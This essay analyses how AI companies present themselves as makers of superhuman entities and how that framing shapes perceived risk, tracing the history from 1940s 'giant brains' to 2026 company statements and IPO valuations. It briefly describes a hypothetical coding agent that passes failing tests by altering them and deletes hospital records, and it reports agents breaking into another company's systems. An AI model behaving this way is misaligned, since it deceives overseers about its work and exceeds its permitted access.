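# AI Developers as Creators of Superhuman Entities: The Framing and Its Effect on Perceived Risk

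## What does it mean to present a company as the creator of a superhuman entity?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work for which people normally use their minds, such as answering questions or writing computer code. Unlike most manufacturers, several of the companies that build it tell the public that they are making machines that will surpass human beings and might escape human control or even destroy humanity. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes a rival called Claude. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), a speech to a conference in Berkeley, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

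The creator framing is a developer's description of itself as the maker of a superhuman entity. Clark has noticed how odd it sounds. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Clark imagined Ford admitting that it could not rule out its cars deciding to run over crowds of people, and adding that this was "a long-term research challenge". People disagree about whether the AI companies are right about the danger, and about how talk of danger affects public fear, blame and the law. Someone can have a firm view on one of these disputes and none on the other.

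### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work. Companies define it differently, so two executives who both promise AGI may be promising different things. Superintelligence is a system that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. A chess program that can beat every living player is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. Companies also use this term loosely. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, wrote of "domain-specific superintelligence" in an essay carried by the news site interest.co.nz, which is close to a contradiction under the usual definition.

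An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss includes futures where everyone survives but people never again run their own affairs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stories about existential risk from AI. In the older kind, AI systems seize control quickly. In the newer kind, people gradually hand over their jobs, culture and political decisions until they cannot take them back, which can happen without AI rebelling. Jedlička doubts that the gradual stories would unfold as written, because they leave out the people who would organise and resist.

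### Four claims

A speaker who uses the creator framing makes four claims at once:

- The product is an entity and not a tool.
- It is, or will be, more capable than people.
- It may be uncontrollable.
- Its makers understand it best.

Listeners easily take these as one idea. In practice people hold them in all sorts of combinations.

Someone can believe that an AI is an entity without thinking it brilliant or dangerous. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, cites a study of 582 posts from a forum for users of the companion chatbot Replika. Some of those users treated the chatbot as though it had feelings and needs that they were obliged to look after. Calling an AI an entity doesn't have to mean calling it conscious, either. Clark told his audience that his argument did not depend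 on whether AI systems are really self-aware; he is scared by complicated behaviour that nobody can fully explain or predict.

Some systems also fall between tool and entity. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people still set its objectives and limits. Much of what companies now sell fits that description, which is one reason arguments over whether AI is a tool or a creature tend to repeat without being settled.

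A developer can promise a machine more capable than people and deny that people will lose control of it. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman announced a team to build superintelligence that stays "grounded and controllable", and he called the goal "a practical technology". He describes what he intends to build but doesn't show that he can build it, and his stated wish to avoid "an unbounded entity with total autonomy" suggests that he takes the possibility of one seriously.

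Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described AI as both a tool and a possible danger when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, according to the rush record of the hearing in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023). Senator Richard Blumenthal read him his own earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman replied, on the subject of jobs, that people should think of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature". Minutes later he said that if the technology went wrong it could "go quite wrong". Speaking to reporters the same day, he called the anxious, science-fiction way of seeing AI "the wrong frame", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI*. These statements are consistent because GPT-4 was a product on sale and superhuman intelligence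 was a forecast, but a listener who misses that distinction will confuse the two.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur who testified beside Altman, worried about control without believing that superhuman machines were near. He compared the systems of 2023 to bulls in a china shop, "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control", and suggested then that AGI might be fifty years off, though the systems have changed a great deal since. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, rejected both the idea of AI as an entity and the worry about losing control of it. She said that AI was "just a tool", that its systems were "within our control today", and that Congress should regulate particular uses rather than the technology itself.

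Developers can claim to know best without presenting their technology as a superhuman entity. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said in 2023 that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible", as Futurism quoted him. Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (2023) also reported his argument that the companies should set the boundaries. A banker or a nuclear engineer could say the same about banking or reactors. Yet in an interview that appears in GZERO Media's *TRANSCRIPT*, under a headline about controlling AI before it controls us, Schmidt asked for "people beyond computer scientists" in the discussion. His model was the early Cold War, when physicists worked out nuclear deterrence with historians and economists.

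"Best" is also ambiguous here. Clark said that companies are growing systems they "do not fully understand", and Marcus made much the same complaint. Both could be right even if the makers know more than anyone outside. But even the best-informed person is a weak guide to something nobody fully understands, and a legislator has to decide how much to defer to that person.

### Framing, and how to measure it

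Framing means steering an audience towards certain judgments by choosing which features of a thing to stress. It does not require saying anything false. Freire and colleagues discuss comparing GPT-4 to a library and to a junior scientist. People who think of it as a library will notice how much it depends on what humans have already written, while those who think of it as a junior scientist will credit it with understanding and initiative.

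Researchers measure a framing effect by giving randomly assigned groups different descriptions of the same thing, asking for their views before and after reading, and comparing how much each group's answers change. For example, in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), one group read that language models "behave in ways" that defy established theory, while another read that the models "exhibit patterns" that challenge it.

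### One program, two descriptions

Suppose a program takes requests from a company's programmers, breaks each one into steps, writes code, runs the tests and tries again until they pass. Its developer made it by training a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, on a huge amount of existing code. The developer's engineers cannot trace why it writes one line instead of another. One known fault is that it occasionally makes a failing test pass by changing the test.

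A marketing department could present it as office software:

> This add-on for software teams drafts and tests code from your instructions. Administrators choose which files it can change, and a staff member approves every update. Drafts may contain errors.

Or the same department could present it as a new kind of mind:

> We have grown an intelligence that programs. It has absorbed more code than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. It plans its own work, and it has learned to deceive the tests we set it. We do not fully understand how it thinks, and its successors will be far more capable. We are proceeding with great care.

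An engineer who knew the program could defend all of this except the forecast and the few loaded words that people argue over ("intelligence", "deceive", "thinks").

Describing a company as the creator of a superhuman entity, rather than the maker of a program, changes how much danger readers imagine, even though the program makes the same number of mistakes either way. Readers who are told about a program will judge the danger by what it can reach: a faulty update, lost records, maybe a leak of customers' data. An insurer could put a price on those harms. Readers who are told about a superhuman entity have no such limit, and if they take the description seriously, they will start comparing the program with epidemics and nuclear weapons.

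They will also picture different dangers. Anyone who thinks of office software will call the altered test a bug and ask about reliability, security and perhaps programmers' jobs. These are present harms, meaning damage that AI already does or that critics say it already does. Anyone who thinks of a new mind may see the altered test as an early sign of existential risk, in which a machine works against its makers.

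The office description leaves many people in control. An administrator sets permissions, an employee approves updates, the customer can cancel, and a regulator can apply the rules for other software. The second description shows only the developers, who become both the source of the danger and the only guard against it. But the office description is also misleading, because it omits that engineers cannot trace the program's choices. A customer may therefore trust the approval step more than they should.

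Suppose the program deletes a hospital's appointment records. People who think of it as office software will blame the developer for a defective product or the hospital for giving the program too much access, while people who think of it as a mind may say the AI did it. Freire and colleagues warn that companies could evade blame this way, by attributing failures to their AI "agent". But the framing could also make a company easier to blame. If it announced that it did not understand its creation and then sold it to hospitals, the hospital's lawyers could use that announcement against it.

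Each description makes its own conclusions easy to draw, but experiments are needed to show whether real readers draw them. Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording alone changed opinions little, while articles about AI's dangers changed some views. The two invented descriptions also differ in content, since administrators appear only in one and the forecast only in the other.

### Truth and motive

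People who dislike the creator framing tend to ask why the companies use it, and those who accept it tend to ask whether the danger is real, but answering one question does not settle the other.

A true warning can be good advertising. If a chemical firm prints on its drums that the contents will burn skin, buyers learn to wear gloves, but they also learn that the acid is strong. A sincere warning can also be false. Jedlička uses the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy and the familiar example of a bank run. A customer may sincerely but wrongly tell her neighbours that a sound bank is about to collapse. If enough of them believe her and withdraw their money, the bank does collapse. Talk of danger can therefore affect what happens, even if the danger wasn't real at first.

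Rejecting a claim purely because of who made it, or why, is the genetic fallacy. But motive does affect how strong a warning is as evidence. Suppose a listener puts the chance of serious danger at 10 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then hears a company warn of it. If the company would have given the same warning whether or not the danger existed, she has learned nothing and should stay at 10 per cent. If the company is three times as likely to warn when the danger is real, her odds become 3 to 9, and the chance rises to 25 per cent. A commercial motive moves that factor of three towards one. It cannot take her below the 10 per cent she started with, so a listener who dismisses the warning still has no reason to feel safe and needs evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word.

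### The charge and the reply

Critics accuse the companies of selling through fear. In their view, a firm that says its product could end the world is mainly telling investors, customers and governments that the product is immensely powerful. Opponents who repeat the claim to condemn it spread it further, which the historian of technology Lee Vinsel named criti-hype. The critics add that worry about a future catastrophe draws public attention away from the fraud, bias and surveillance that AI already makes easier. And if only the makers understand the entity, legislators will ask them how to regulate it, and the firms will end up with more power than they had before the warning.

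Defenders, many of whom work at the companies, reply that they are warning people because they are worried. They think the systems are becoming more capable and harder to predict, and that a developer who believed this and kept quiet would deserve far more criticism than one who spoke up. Clark says he came to his view reluctantly and that reassurance has financial backers too, with some people spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a tool. He thinks it would be dangerous to reassure people and stop examining the systems. He also wants the public to force companies like his to publish what they know about AI's effects on jobs, mental health and children, and about systems whose goals depart from what people want.

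## When did AI developers start to talk this way, and what do they say now?

For the first decades of electronic computing, the firms that sold computers told the public that they were tools, while journalists and a few scientists compared them to minds. Developers began calling their own field a threat to humanity much later. One of the earliest was Shane Legg, a co-founder of the London company DeepMind (now part of Google), who told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". When Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others launched OpenAI in December 2015, such warnings became part of how a company introduced itself.

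### Giant brains

American newspapers were writing about giant electronic brains by 1947. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley, who had spent ten months in Harvard's computing laboratory, published the first popular book about computers, *Giant brains; or, Machines that think* (Berkeley, 1949). He reasoned that nobody could watch a living human brain at work in detail without harming it, so people would have to define thinking by behaviour. By that definition, a person is thinking when they add 12 and 8, read a signpost and choose a road, or find an address on a map. The machines of the 1940s could add, choose between two procedures and look things up, and Berkeley concluded: "A machine, therefore, can think."

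Most people today would say that Berkeley's definition of a mechanical brain was too broad. The machine only had to handle information, move it between its own parts and control the order of its operations flexibly. *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that Berkeley's readers could build such a brain at home from two light bulbs, some relays and a pair of paper-tape readers. The founders of AI research in the 1950s dropped his definition. They counted as thought only the things that computers still found hard, such as learning or using language, so the field of AI shrank every time somebody solved one of its problems.

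Berkeley wrote about the machines "as if they were living" to make the subject vivid, and added that of course they were not. His last chapter is about danger and begins with *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, the Czech play in which robots kill every human except one. Berkeley doubted that real machines would endanger people of their own "free will". He feared mass unemployment and "antisocial human beings" getting hold of the controls.

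He had a plan for both. Governments would regulate privately owned machines, as they did railways and banks, and would spread the profits from automation fairly. An international agency, perhaps part of the United Nations, would inspect the factories that made automatic weapons and check what problems the giant brains were working on. He admitted that the plan was "glaringly impractical", because it assumed that people were reasonable. AI companies now propose similar oversight, but they want inspectors to watch the machines as well as the people using them.

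People who built computers mostly disliked being told they had built brains. When John Kobler wrote about the new machines in *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950), The Saturday Evening Post billed them as "electronic monsters". Howard Aiken, who ran the Harvard laboratory, told Kobler that they "can't think any more than a stone". Thomas J. Watson, the president of IBM, said that no machine could take scientists' place, and that his company's calculator only gave them more time for creative work. The men who ran that calculator agreed with Watson, but Kobler noticed that they patted it when it worked and scolded it when it didn't. One told him it had a temperament.

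The mathematician Norbert Wiener was the main exception. During the war he had worked on an anti-aircraft device that predicted how a pilot would try to dodge, and he found the resemblance between such machines and human beings close and worrying. About 13 years after his book *Cybernetics*, he warned in the essay *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that learning machines might develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". Jack Clark of Anthropic makes much the same complaint about the systems his company sells, but Wiener had drawn back from the work. In 1947 he refused to speak at a Harvard symposium because the armed forces were using computers, and he said he would publish nothing more that "irresponsible militarists" could turn to harm.

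### What IBM told its customers

Writers on AI and public fear often tell a story about IBM. According to IT Jungle (2014), a trade newsletter, the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that introduced the term "artificial intelligence" frightened IBM's customers so badly that orders for its 701 computer dried up. IBM then suspended its AI research and had its sales force reassure customers that "computers can only do what we program them to do".

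Historians support the gist of this account, but some of the details look wrong. Ensmenger (2010), in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, confirms that the press was alarmed. In 1950, *Time* asked whether man could build a superman. *Collier's* asked readers whether a mechanical brain could replace them, and *Fortune* expected "office robots" to do away with much of the human element in offices. Ensmenger also confirms that IBM worked deliberately to calm people down, but its efforts started in the early 1950s, several years before the Dartmouth meeting.

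One product of that campaign was *Desk Set*, a 1957 romantic comedy with Spencer Tracy and Katharine Hepburn. IBM sponsored part of the film and supplied the equipment, operators and training. Tracy's character brings a computer into a broadcasting company's reference library, where Hepburn's character and her librarians suspect it will replace them. When a technician types "Curfew" instead of "Corfu", the machine malfunctions and is fixed with a bobby pin. Ensmenger says the film presents computers as "useful but dimwitted servants". He thinks many office workers in the audience had more to fear than Hepburn's character did, since the film mentions a second computer in the payroll department but never shows what happened to the payroll clerks. With a few exceptions, though, the computers of that period did not put large numbers of people out of work.

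The claim about IBM's research also needs correcting, because the National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* gives a different order of events. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM was one of the four people who proposed the Dartmouth workshop, and IBM afterwards welcomed its organiser, John McCarthy, into its laboratories. The company's interest cooled later. An internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI, though some work on checkers and chess continued. It would also be odd for the 701 to have lost its orders in 1956, because IBM was by then replacing it with the 704.

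Almost everyone in the field was saying that machines do only what they are told. *Science News* published *Electronic Brains Must Be Told What to Think* (1949) seven years before the Dartmouth workshop, and Kobler wrote in 1950 that "the robot can do only what it's told". Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, was still explaining to *Fortune* readers that a programmer had to tell the machine both what to do and how, in minute detail. IBM's salesmen very likely said the same, though it is less certain that their managers gave them that exact sentence as a script.

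In the same few years that IBM was telling office workers that computers were dim, it was showing investors one that could learn. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, had written a program that played checkers and improved with practice. According to a book quoted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, IBM's president had the program shown to shareholders after its television debut in February 1956 and predicted that it would add fifteen points to the share price. The price rose by that much, according to the book, although share prices rise for many reasons.

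People inside the company saw less of this glamour. In *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, Samuel (1983) recalled that IBM "did not take kindly" to an engineer spending company time on checkers. He did his computing between eleven at night and seven in the morning, on machines waiting on the factory's test floor.

### The last invention

The idea that a machine might improve itself beyond human control comes from outside the computer companies. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, expected that sufficiently capable machines would bring "an explosive development in science" in which human scientists "might have to take a back seat" (Good, 1962). He thought the machines would also give political and economic advice, which people would need partly because the machines had caused overpopulation and unemployment.

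In 1965, I. J. Good gave lasting form to the argument that machines could surpass human intelligence. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

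The argument depends on each improvement being about as easy for the machines to make as the last. If each gain in intelligence takes much more effort than the one before, progress slows and there is no explosion. Good did not settle in 1965 whether this would happen. AI companies now use the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems designing better AI systems with little human help, and the idea is central to their public statements in 2026.

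Samuel, a developer, came close to this language early. In 1962 he wrote that people would be able to make machines that "outperform man in most forms of mental activity", and that existing computers could probably do it already if programmers were clever enough. He saw nothing to fear in that. He said the limitation was the programmer, who had to be smarter than the machine to make it look smart. In 1964 he predicted that by 1984 computers would learn from experience and converse freely with their users. In 1983 he told an audience of AI researchers that he had "completely missed the mark".

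He had also once hoped to raise money with a superhuman machine. Before he joined IBM, he and his colleagues at the University of Illinois planned to have their computer, which did not yet exist, beat a checkers champion so that they could ask the university's trustees for more funds. He later said of the plan, "How naive can one be?"

By the early 1970s, according to Communications of the ACM, military and government funders were becoming reluctant to pay for some of the best-known AI projects because researchers had not delivered on promises like these. In the following years, some people preferred other names for their work because "artificial intelligence" had a bad reputation. For a long time after that, a company had little to gain by saying it was building a mind.

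### Musk, Altman and the founding of OpenAI

The language came back in 2014, this time from celebrities. Stephen Hawking said superintelligence could mean the end of the human race, and Bill Gates said he did not understand why some people were unconcerned. That October, Musk, who ran SpaceX and Tesla, said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with artificial intelligence "we are summoning the demon". He did not yet have an AI laboratory, so he was talking about other people's work. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a primer for general readers, also quotes him as calling superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and notes that he gave $10 million of his own money for research on the danger.

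In February 2015 Altman, then head of the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity. Senator Blumenthal read this claim back to him eight years later. Altman thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everybody. He deliberately avoided the word "artificial", writing that when such an intelligence arrived, "there will be nothing artificial about it".

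Altman's follow-up post argued for regulation. A reader later reposted both on a forum as *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*. Altman gave several reasons why so few people were working on a remedy: many were "almost proud" of their belief that silicon would never do what their neurons did, the problem was very hard, and superhuman machine intelligence was "probably still decades away". He was not selling an AI system when he wrote this, so it is harder to dismiss as advertising than his later statements, but he was a professional technology investor and helped found an AI company later that year.

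OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit that would advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They also meant to share their research widely, and an interviewer asked Musk and Altman whether this would help a villain like Dr. Evil as much as anyone else. In their answer, reproduced in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Altman said that most people are good and together can contain the bad ones, and that in the same way "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of one AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else", with nothing to counteract it if it went wrong.

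The blog objected that Musk and Altman kept discussing who would use such an intelligence, as if it were an ordinary appliance. If it really is a billion times more powerful than anything else, the person who switches it on may have no control over what it does next. Their reply to the Dr. Evil question treats AI as a tool that good people can use too, while Altman's blog posts treat it as something that might wipe those people out. The company has held both ideas since it was founded.

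In 2018, OpenAI published a Charter that defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company said it would aim to make sure AGI benefited everyone. Its leaders worried that the last stretch of development would become a race with no time for precautions, so they also committed OpenAI to stop competing with another safety-minded project and start helping it if that project came close to AGI first. OpenAI would judge for itself when a rival was close enough and careful enough for this commitment to apply.

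### The essays since 2023

After ChatGPT made OpenAI famous at the end of 2022, the company's executives were writing for governments and the general public. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, Altman described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". This goes well beyond the Charter's definition, since a system could do most paid work better than people and still be worse than they are at much else. Altman acknowledged that some people in the field considered the dangers fictitious. He wrote that he would be delighted if they were right, but that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential".

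In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote about the governance of superintelligence, which they described as more powerful than any technology humanity had dealt with before. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They proposed an international authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, with power to limit how fast AI capability grows. They did not propose stopping development, because they believed that would be both risky and difficult, since somebody else would build it.

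A few days later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did many academics who had no AI products to sell. The statement gives no probability or date and does not say who should act, which is probably why so many people could sign it. Someone could agree with it whether they thought the risk was one in a thousand or one in two.

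Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic with several colleagues, said less about the future in those years than Altman did. He explained why in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He did not want to sound like a propagandist, and he was put off by executives who talk about the world after AGI as though each were "a prophet leading their people to salvation". He also disliked the term AGI, which he associated with science fiction and hype, and wrote "powerful AI" instead. He then suggested that powerful AI might be like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and could fit the next fifty or hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. He presented this as a guess about what would happen if everything went right. Even so, few chief executives have described a product so grandly, and readers have remembered the description better than his criticism of other executives.

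Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) is much calmer in tone than his posts of ten years earlier. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, but that daily life would go on much as before, with people still loving their families and swimming in lakes. He warned that the systems might not learn to act on what people really want over the long term, and he put solving this problem ahead of making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He also wrote that the industry was building "a brain for the world". The phrase resembles Berkeley's language, but in 1950 computer makers complained about such descriptions.

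The word "superintelligence" then spread to companies that had not used it much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025) that developing it was "now in sight". He promised to give it to individuals to use for their own goals, whereas he said rivals wanted to direct it centrally and automate all valuable work. He briefly addressed safety, saying that superintelligence would raise new concerns and that Meta would be careful about which models it released for anyone to download.

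Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has moved away from the idea of AI as an entity. In a 2024 talk, he suggested thinking of AI as something like a new digital species. By 2025, he was arguing that companies should not build AI that seems to be a person. But the "humanist superintelligence" his Microsoft team promises is still meant to outdo people.

Anthropic has taken the opposite approach. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 sets out the character and values the company wants the model to have, and was written with Claude as one of its intended readers. It describes Claude as a new kind of entity, different from human beings and the robots of science fiction, and leaves open whether Claude has any kind of experience. In the same text, Anthropic calls AI possibly one of the most dangerous technologies in human history and describes its own decision to build it as a "calculated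 bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. This argument depends on powerful AI coming anyway, which each company that joins the front makes a little more likely.

Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* appeared the same month. He compared the arrival of powerful AI to a rite of passage for humanity and discussed dangers including AI systems that act against their makers, terrorists with biological weapons, and governments or companies that use AI to seize power. Unlike most of the other essays, his includes AI companies among the possible culprits. He again asked people not to think about AI in a "quasi-religious" way.

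### How the companies compared in 2026

By June 2026 the two best-known companies were both talking about recursive self-improvement, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an AFP report in The Star. Anthropic called this plausible but uncertain. OpenAI predicted that it would arrive by March 2028 and treated it as a goal, since an automated researcher could speed up scientific discovery. OpenAI also promised a personal AI for everyone on Earth, which it said might change life more than electricity or the car had. It expected society to make AI safe as it had eventually made driving safer, with seatbelts, speed limits and licences.

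The argument relies heavily on that comparison. Cars killed many people before seatbelts became normal, and society could learn from those deaths because no single crash threatened everybody. Someone who accepts what Altman wrote in 2015 would not want to learn about superhuman machines that way. OpenAI seemed to accept some of this when it also suggested an international body that could "slow frontier development if necessary".

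Anthropic spoke more openly of "loss of control". Clark said people should want to be able to take a foot off the accelerator and put it on the brake. His company proposed a worldwide system for pausing work on the most advanced AI, provided no competitor used the pause to get ahead. AFP noted that few people expected anyone to meet that condition soon. Meanwhile, both companies were releasing new models every four to six weeks.

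| Company | Entity or tool? | Promise | Danger it names | Role it claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Products are tools; the future system is a "brain for the world" and an automated researcher | A personal AI for everyone, faster science | Systems that do not act on what people want; AI progress too fast to manage | Builds superintelligence, spreads it widely, asks for an international body |
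| Anthropic | A new kind of entity | Breakthroughs in medicine, technology and the economy | Loss of control; weapons; seizure of power | The careful developer at the front; would pause if rivals did |
| Meta | A personal assistant that serves its user's goals | Superintelligence for each individual | New safety concerns, in general terms; central control of AI by others | Hands the technology to individuals |
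| Microsoft AI | A practical technology | Help with medicine, energy and everyday life | An unbounded system with total autonomy | Builds superintelligence within limits |

All four companies say they are building something superhuman. Only Anthropic consistently presents its current product as an entity, and it is also the most specific about what could go wrong. Meta makes the same claim about capability as the others but says the least about danger. So a company can tell the public that its machine will outthink people without causing much alarm, if it describes the machine as belonging to the user.

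### People in the industry who reject the picture

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist when Zuckerberg wrote about superintelligence. He has called the fear that AI will take over the world "preposterously ridiculous". In 2024 he said that before worrying about how to control systems much smarter than people, someone should have the beginnings of a design for one smarter than a house cat. Although AI systems have improved enormously since then, LeCun still maintains that models trained mainly on text will not reach human-level intelligence, and he has left Meta to work on a different approach. He therefore disagrees with the companies about what the machines can become, but he does not deny that a truly superhuman system would need careful design.

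Andrew Ng, who helped to start Google's deep-learning research, said in 2015 that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His objection was about timing, and it has held up less well than LeCun's because AI companies now give dates for when they expect superhuman AI.

Other critics in the industry care more about the role that the companies claim. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, accused Amodei in 2025 of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei angrily denied ever saying so. David Sacks, a technology investor who served as the Trump administration's top adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to bring in regulation that would sideline its competitors, and AFP reports similar arguments from LeCun. Huang has a commercial interest in this dispute too, because Nvidia sells chips to nearly every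 AI developer and does better when more of them are building.

IBM has hardly changed its position since Watson's day. When its representative told the Senate in 2023 that AI was "just a tool", she was repeating what the company had told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1950.

### Whether the companies toned it down in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in early June 2026 that they had filed preliminary papers to sell shares on the stock market, which gave them reason to sound dependable. On 17 June, The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), an article on a trade site, claimed that AI companies had begun to soften their language. It cited a report by Cal Newport, a Georgetown University computer scientist and *New Yorker* writer, that some investors were privately asking founders to stop terrifying the customers they needed. The article predicted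 that "enterprise-grade" would replace "existential", because purchasing managers do not want to justify buying software from a firm that might end the world.

The idea is plausible, but the article offers little evidence for it. The investors are anonymous, the report is second-hand, and the article does not name a single company document that had changed. Only days before, AFP had reported the opposite, that the two companies were sharpening their warnings as they prepared to sell shares. Gary Marcus, the psychologist who testified beside Altman in 2023, thought the talk of slowing down was "pre-IPO marketing" aimed at a public that had turned against AI. The companies could be both softening and sharpening their warnings if sales staff are reassuring customers while chief executives warn governments, much as IBM once told office workers one story and shareholders another.

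Anthropic's promises changed in February 2026, when it revised its safety rules and divided them into two columns. One column lists what the company will refuse to do regardless of what others do, and the other lists what it believes the whole industry should avoid but will not commit to avoiding alone. Its public language about danger did not become milder after that. Amodei called his next major essay, in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

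## What do companies gain from describing their products this way?

Two months after Amodei published that essay, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). So a company can warn the world about its product and still attract plenty of investors. Critics argue that the warnings help attract them.

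### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who teaches the history of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word criti-hype in a 2021 essay. His complaint was mainly about academics and journalists. He thought too many of them accepted a company's claim that its technology would change everything and disputed only whether the change would be good, while neither side asked how well the technology worked. One of his examples was the belief that social media companies can control their users' minds. A critic who repeats that belief gets a more exciting subject, and the companies get what looks like independent confirmation of their power.

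By 2026 the companies were publishing frightening descriptions of their own products, and critics applied Vinsel's argument to them. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues that warnings can be true and still work as advertising, whether or not anyone intends them to. He points out that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI since a famous open letter asked for a pause in its development in March 2023. Investors who pay that much expect the most powerful technology in history, and a machine that could end civilisation sounds like it could be that powerful.

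Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, is more suspicious. Writing on the news site Zeteo in September 2026, he compared the extinction scenario to the plot of a science-fiction film and asked readers not to treat the industry as "the most trustworthy narrators of where the technology is heading". Richard Seymour's article in the socialist magazine Jacobin is titled *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*.

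Vinsel's term fits best where nobody has checked what the technology can do. It applies to forecasts of extinction, which nobody can check in advance, but fits less well where there is a record of what the technology has done. By the time Marx wrote, OpenAI had admitted that its own agents had broken into another company's systems.

### A market as large as all work

A company can claim a larger potential market by saying its machines will do accountants' jobs than by saying it sells accounting software, because it can count accountants' salaries as well as software spending. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market, the revenue it would collect each year if it made every possible sale, was more than $30 trillion. Anthropic had reportedly counted all the work that AI could do, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic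 wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, put the result at about a quarter of the world's annual output. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* asked whether the number would appear in the company's filing at all.

Two invented companies show why a claim like this can make financial sense. Company A makes ordinary office software and will probably do quite well. Company B says it will build a machine that can do any job, and will probably go bankrupt. The numbers below are also invented, and assume that a company that fails is worth nothing.

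| Company | Chance of success | Worth if it succeeds | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, office software | 60% | $50 billion | $30 billion |
| B, as a sceptic sees it | 0.5% | $5 trillion | $25 billion |
| B, as a believer sees it | 2% | $5 trillion | $100 billion |

The average worth is the chance of success multiplied by the prize, which is what an investor would get per company from making many bets of the same kind. The sceptic, who gives B a one in 200 chance, prefers A. The believer, who gives B a one in 50 chance, thinks it is worth more than three times as much as A, even though she expects it to fail. They disagree only about that chance, which no one can measure. Persuading investors to accept the believer's estimate instead of the sceptic's would add $75 billion to B's value, and a worried speech by its chief executive might do it.

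The danger hardly lowers the price. Suppose that in one out of ten cases where B succeeds, its machine wrecks the world and the shares become worthless. The believer's average falls only from $100 billion to $90 billion, because shareholders cannot lose more than they paid. Everyone else on Earth faces a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe without getting any shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi makes a similar point as a joke, writing that Anthropic might kill everyone, but in that case its shares and its bonds "perform identically".

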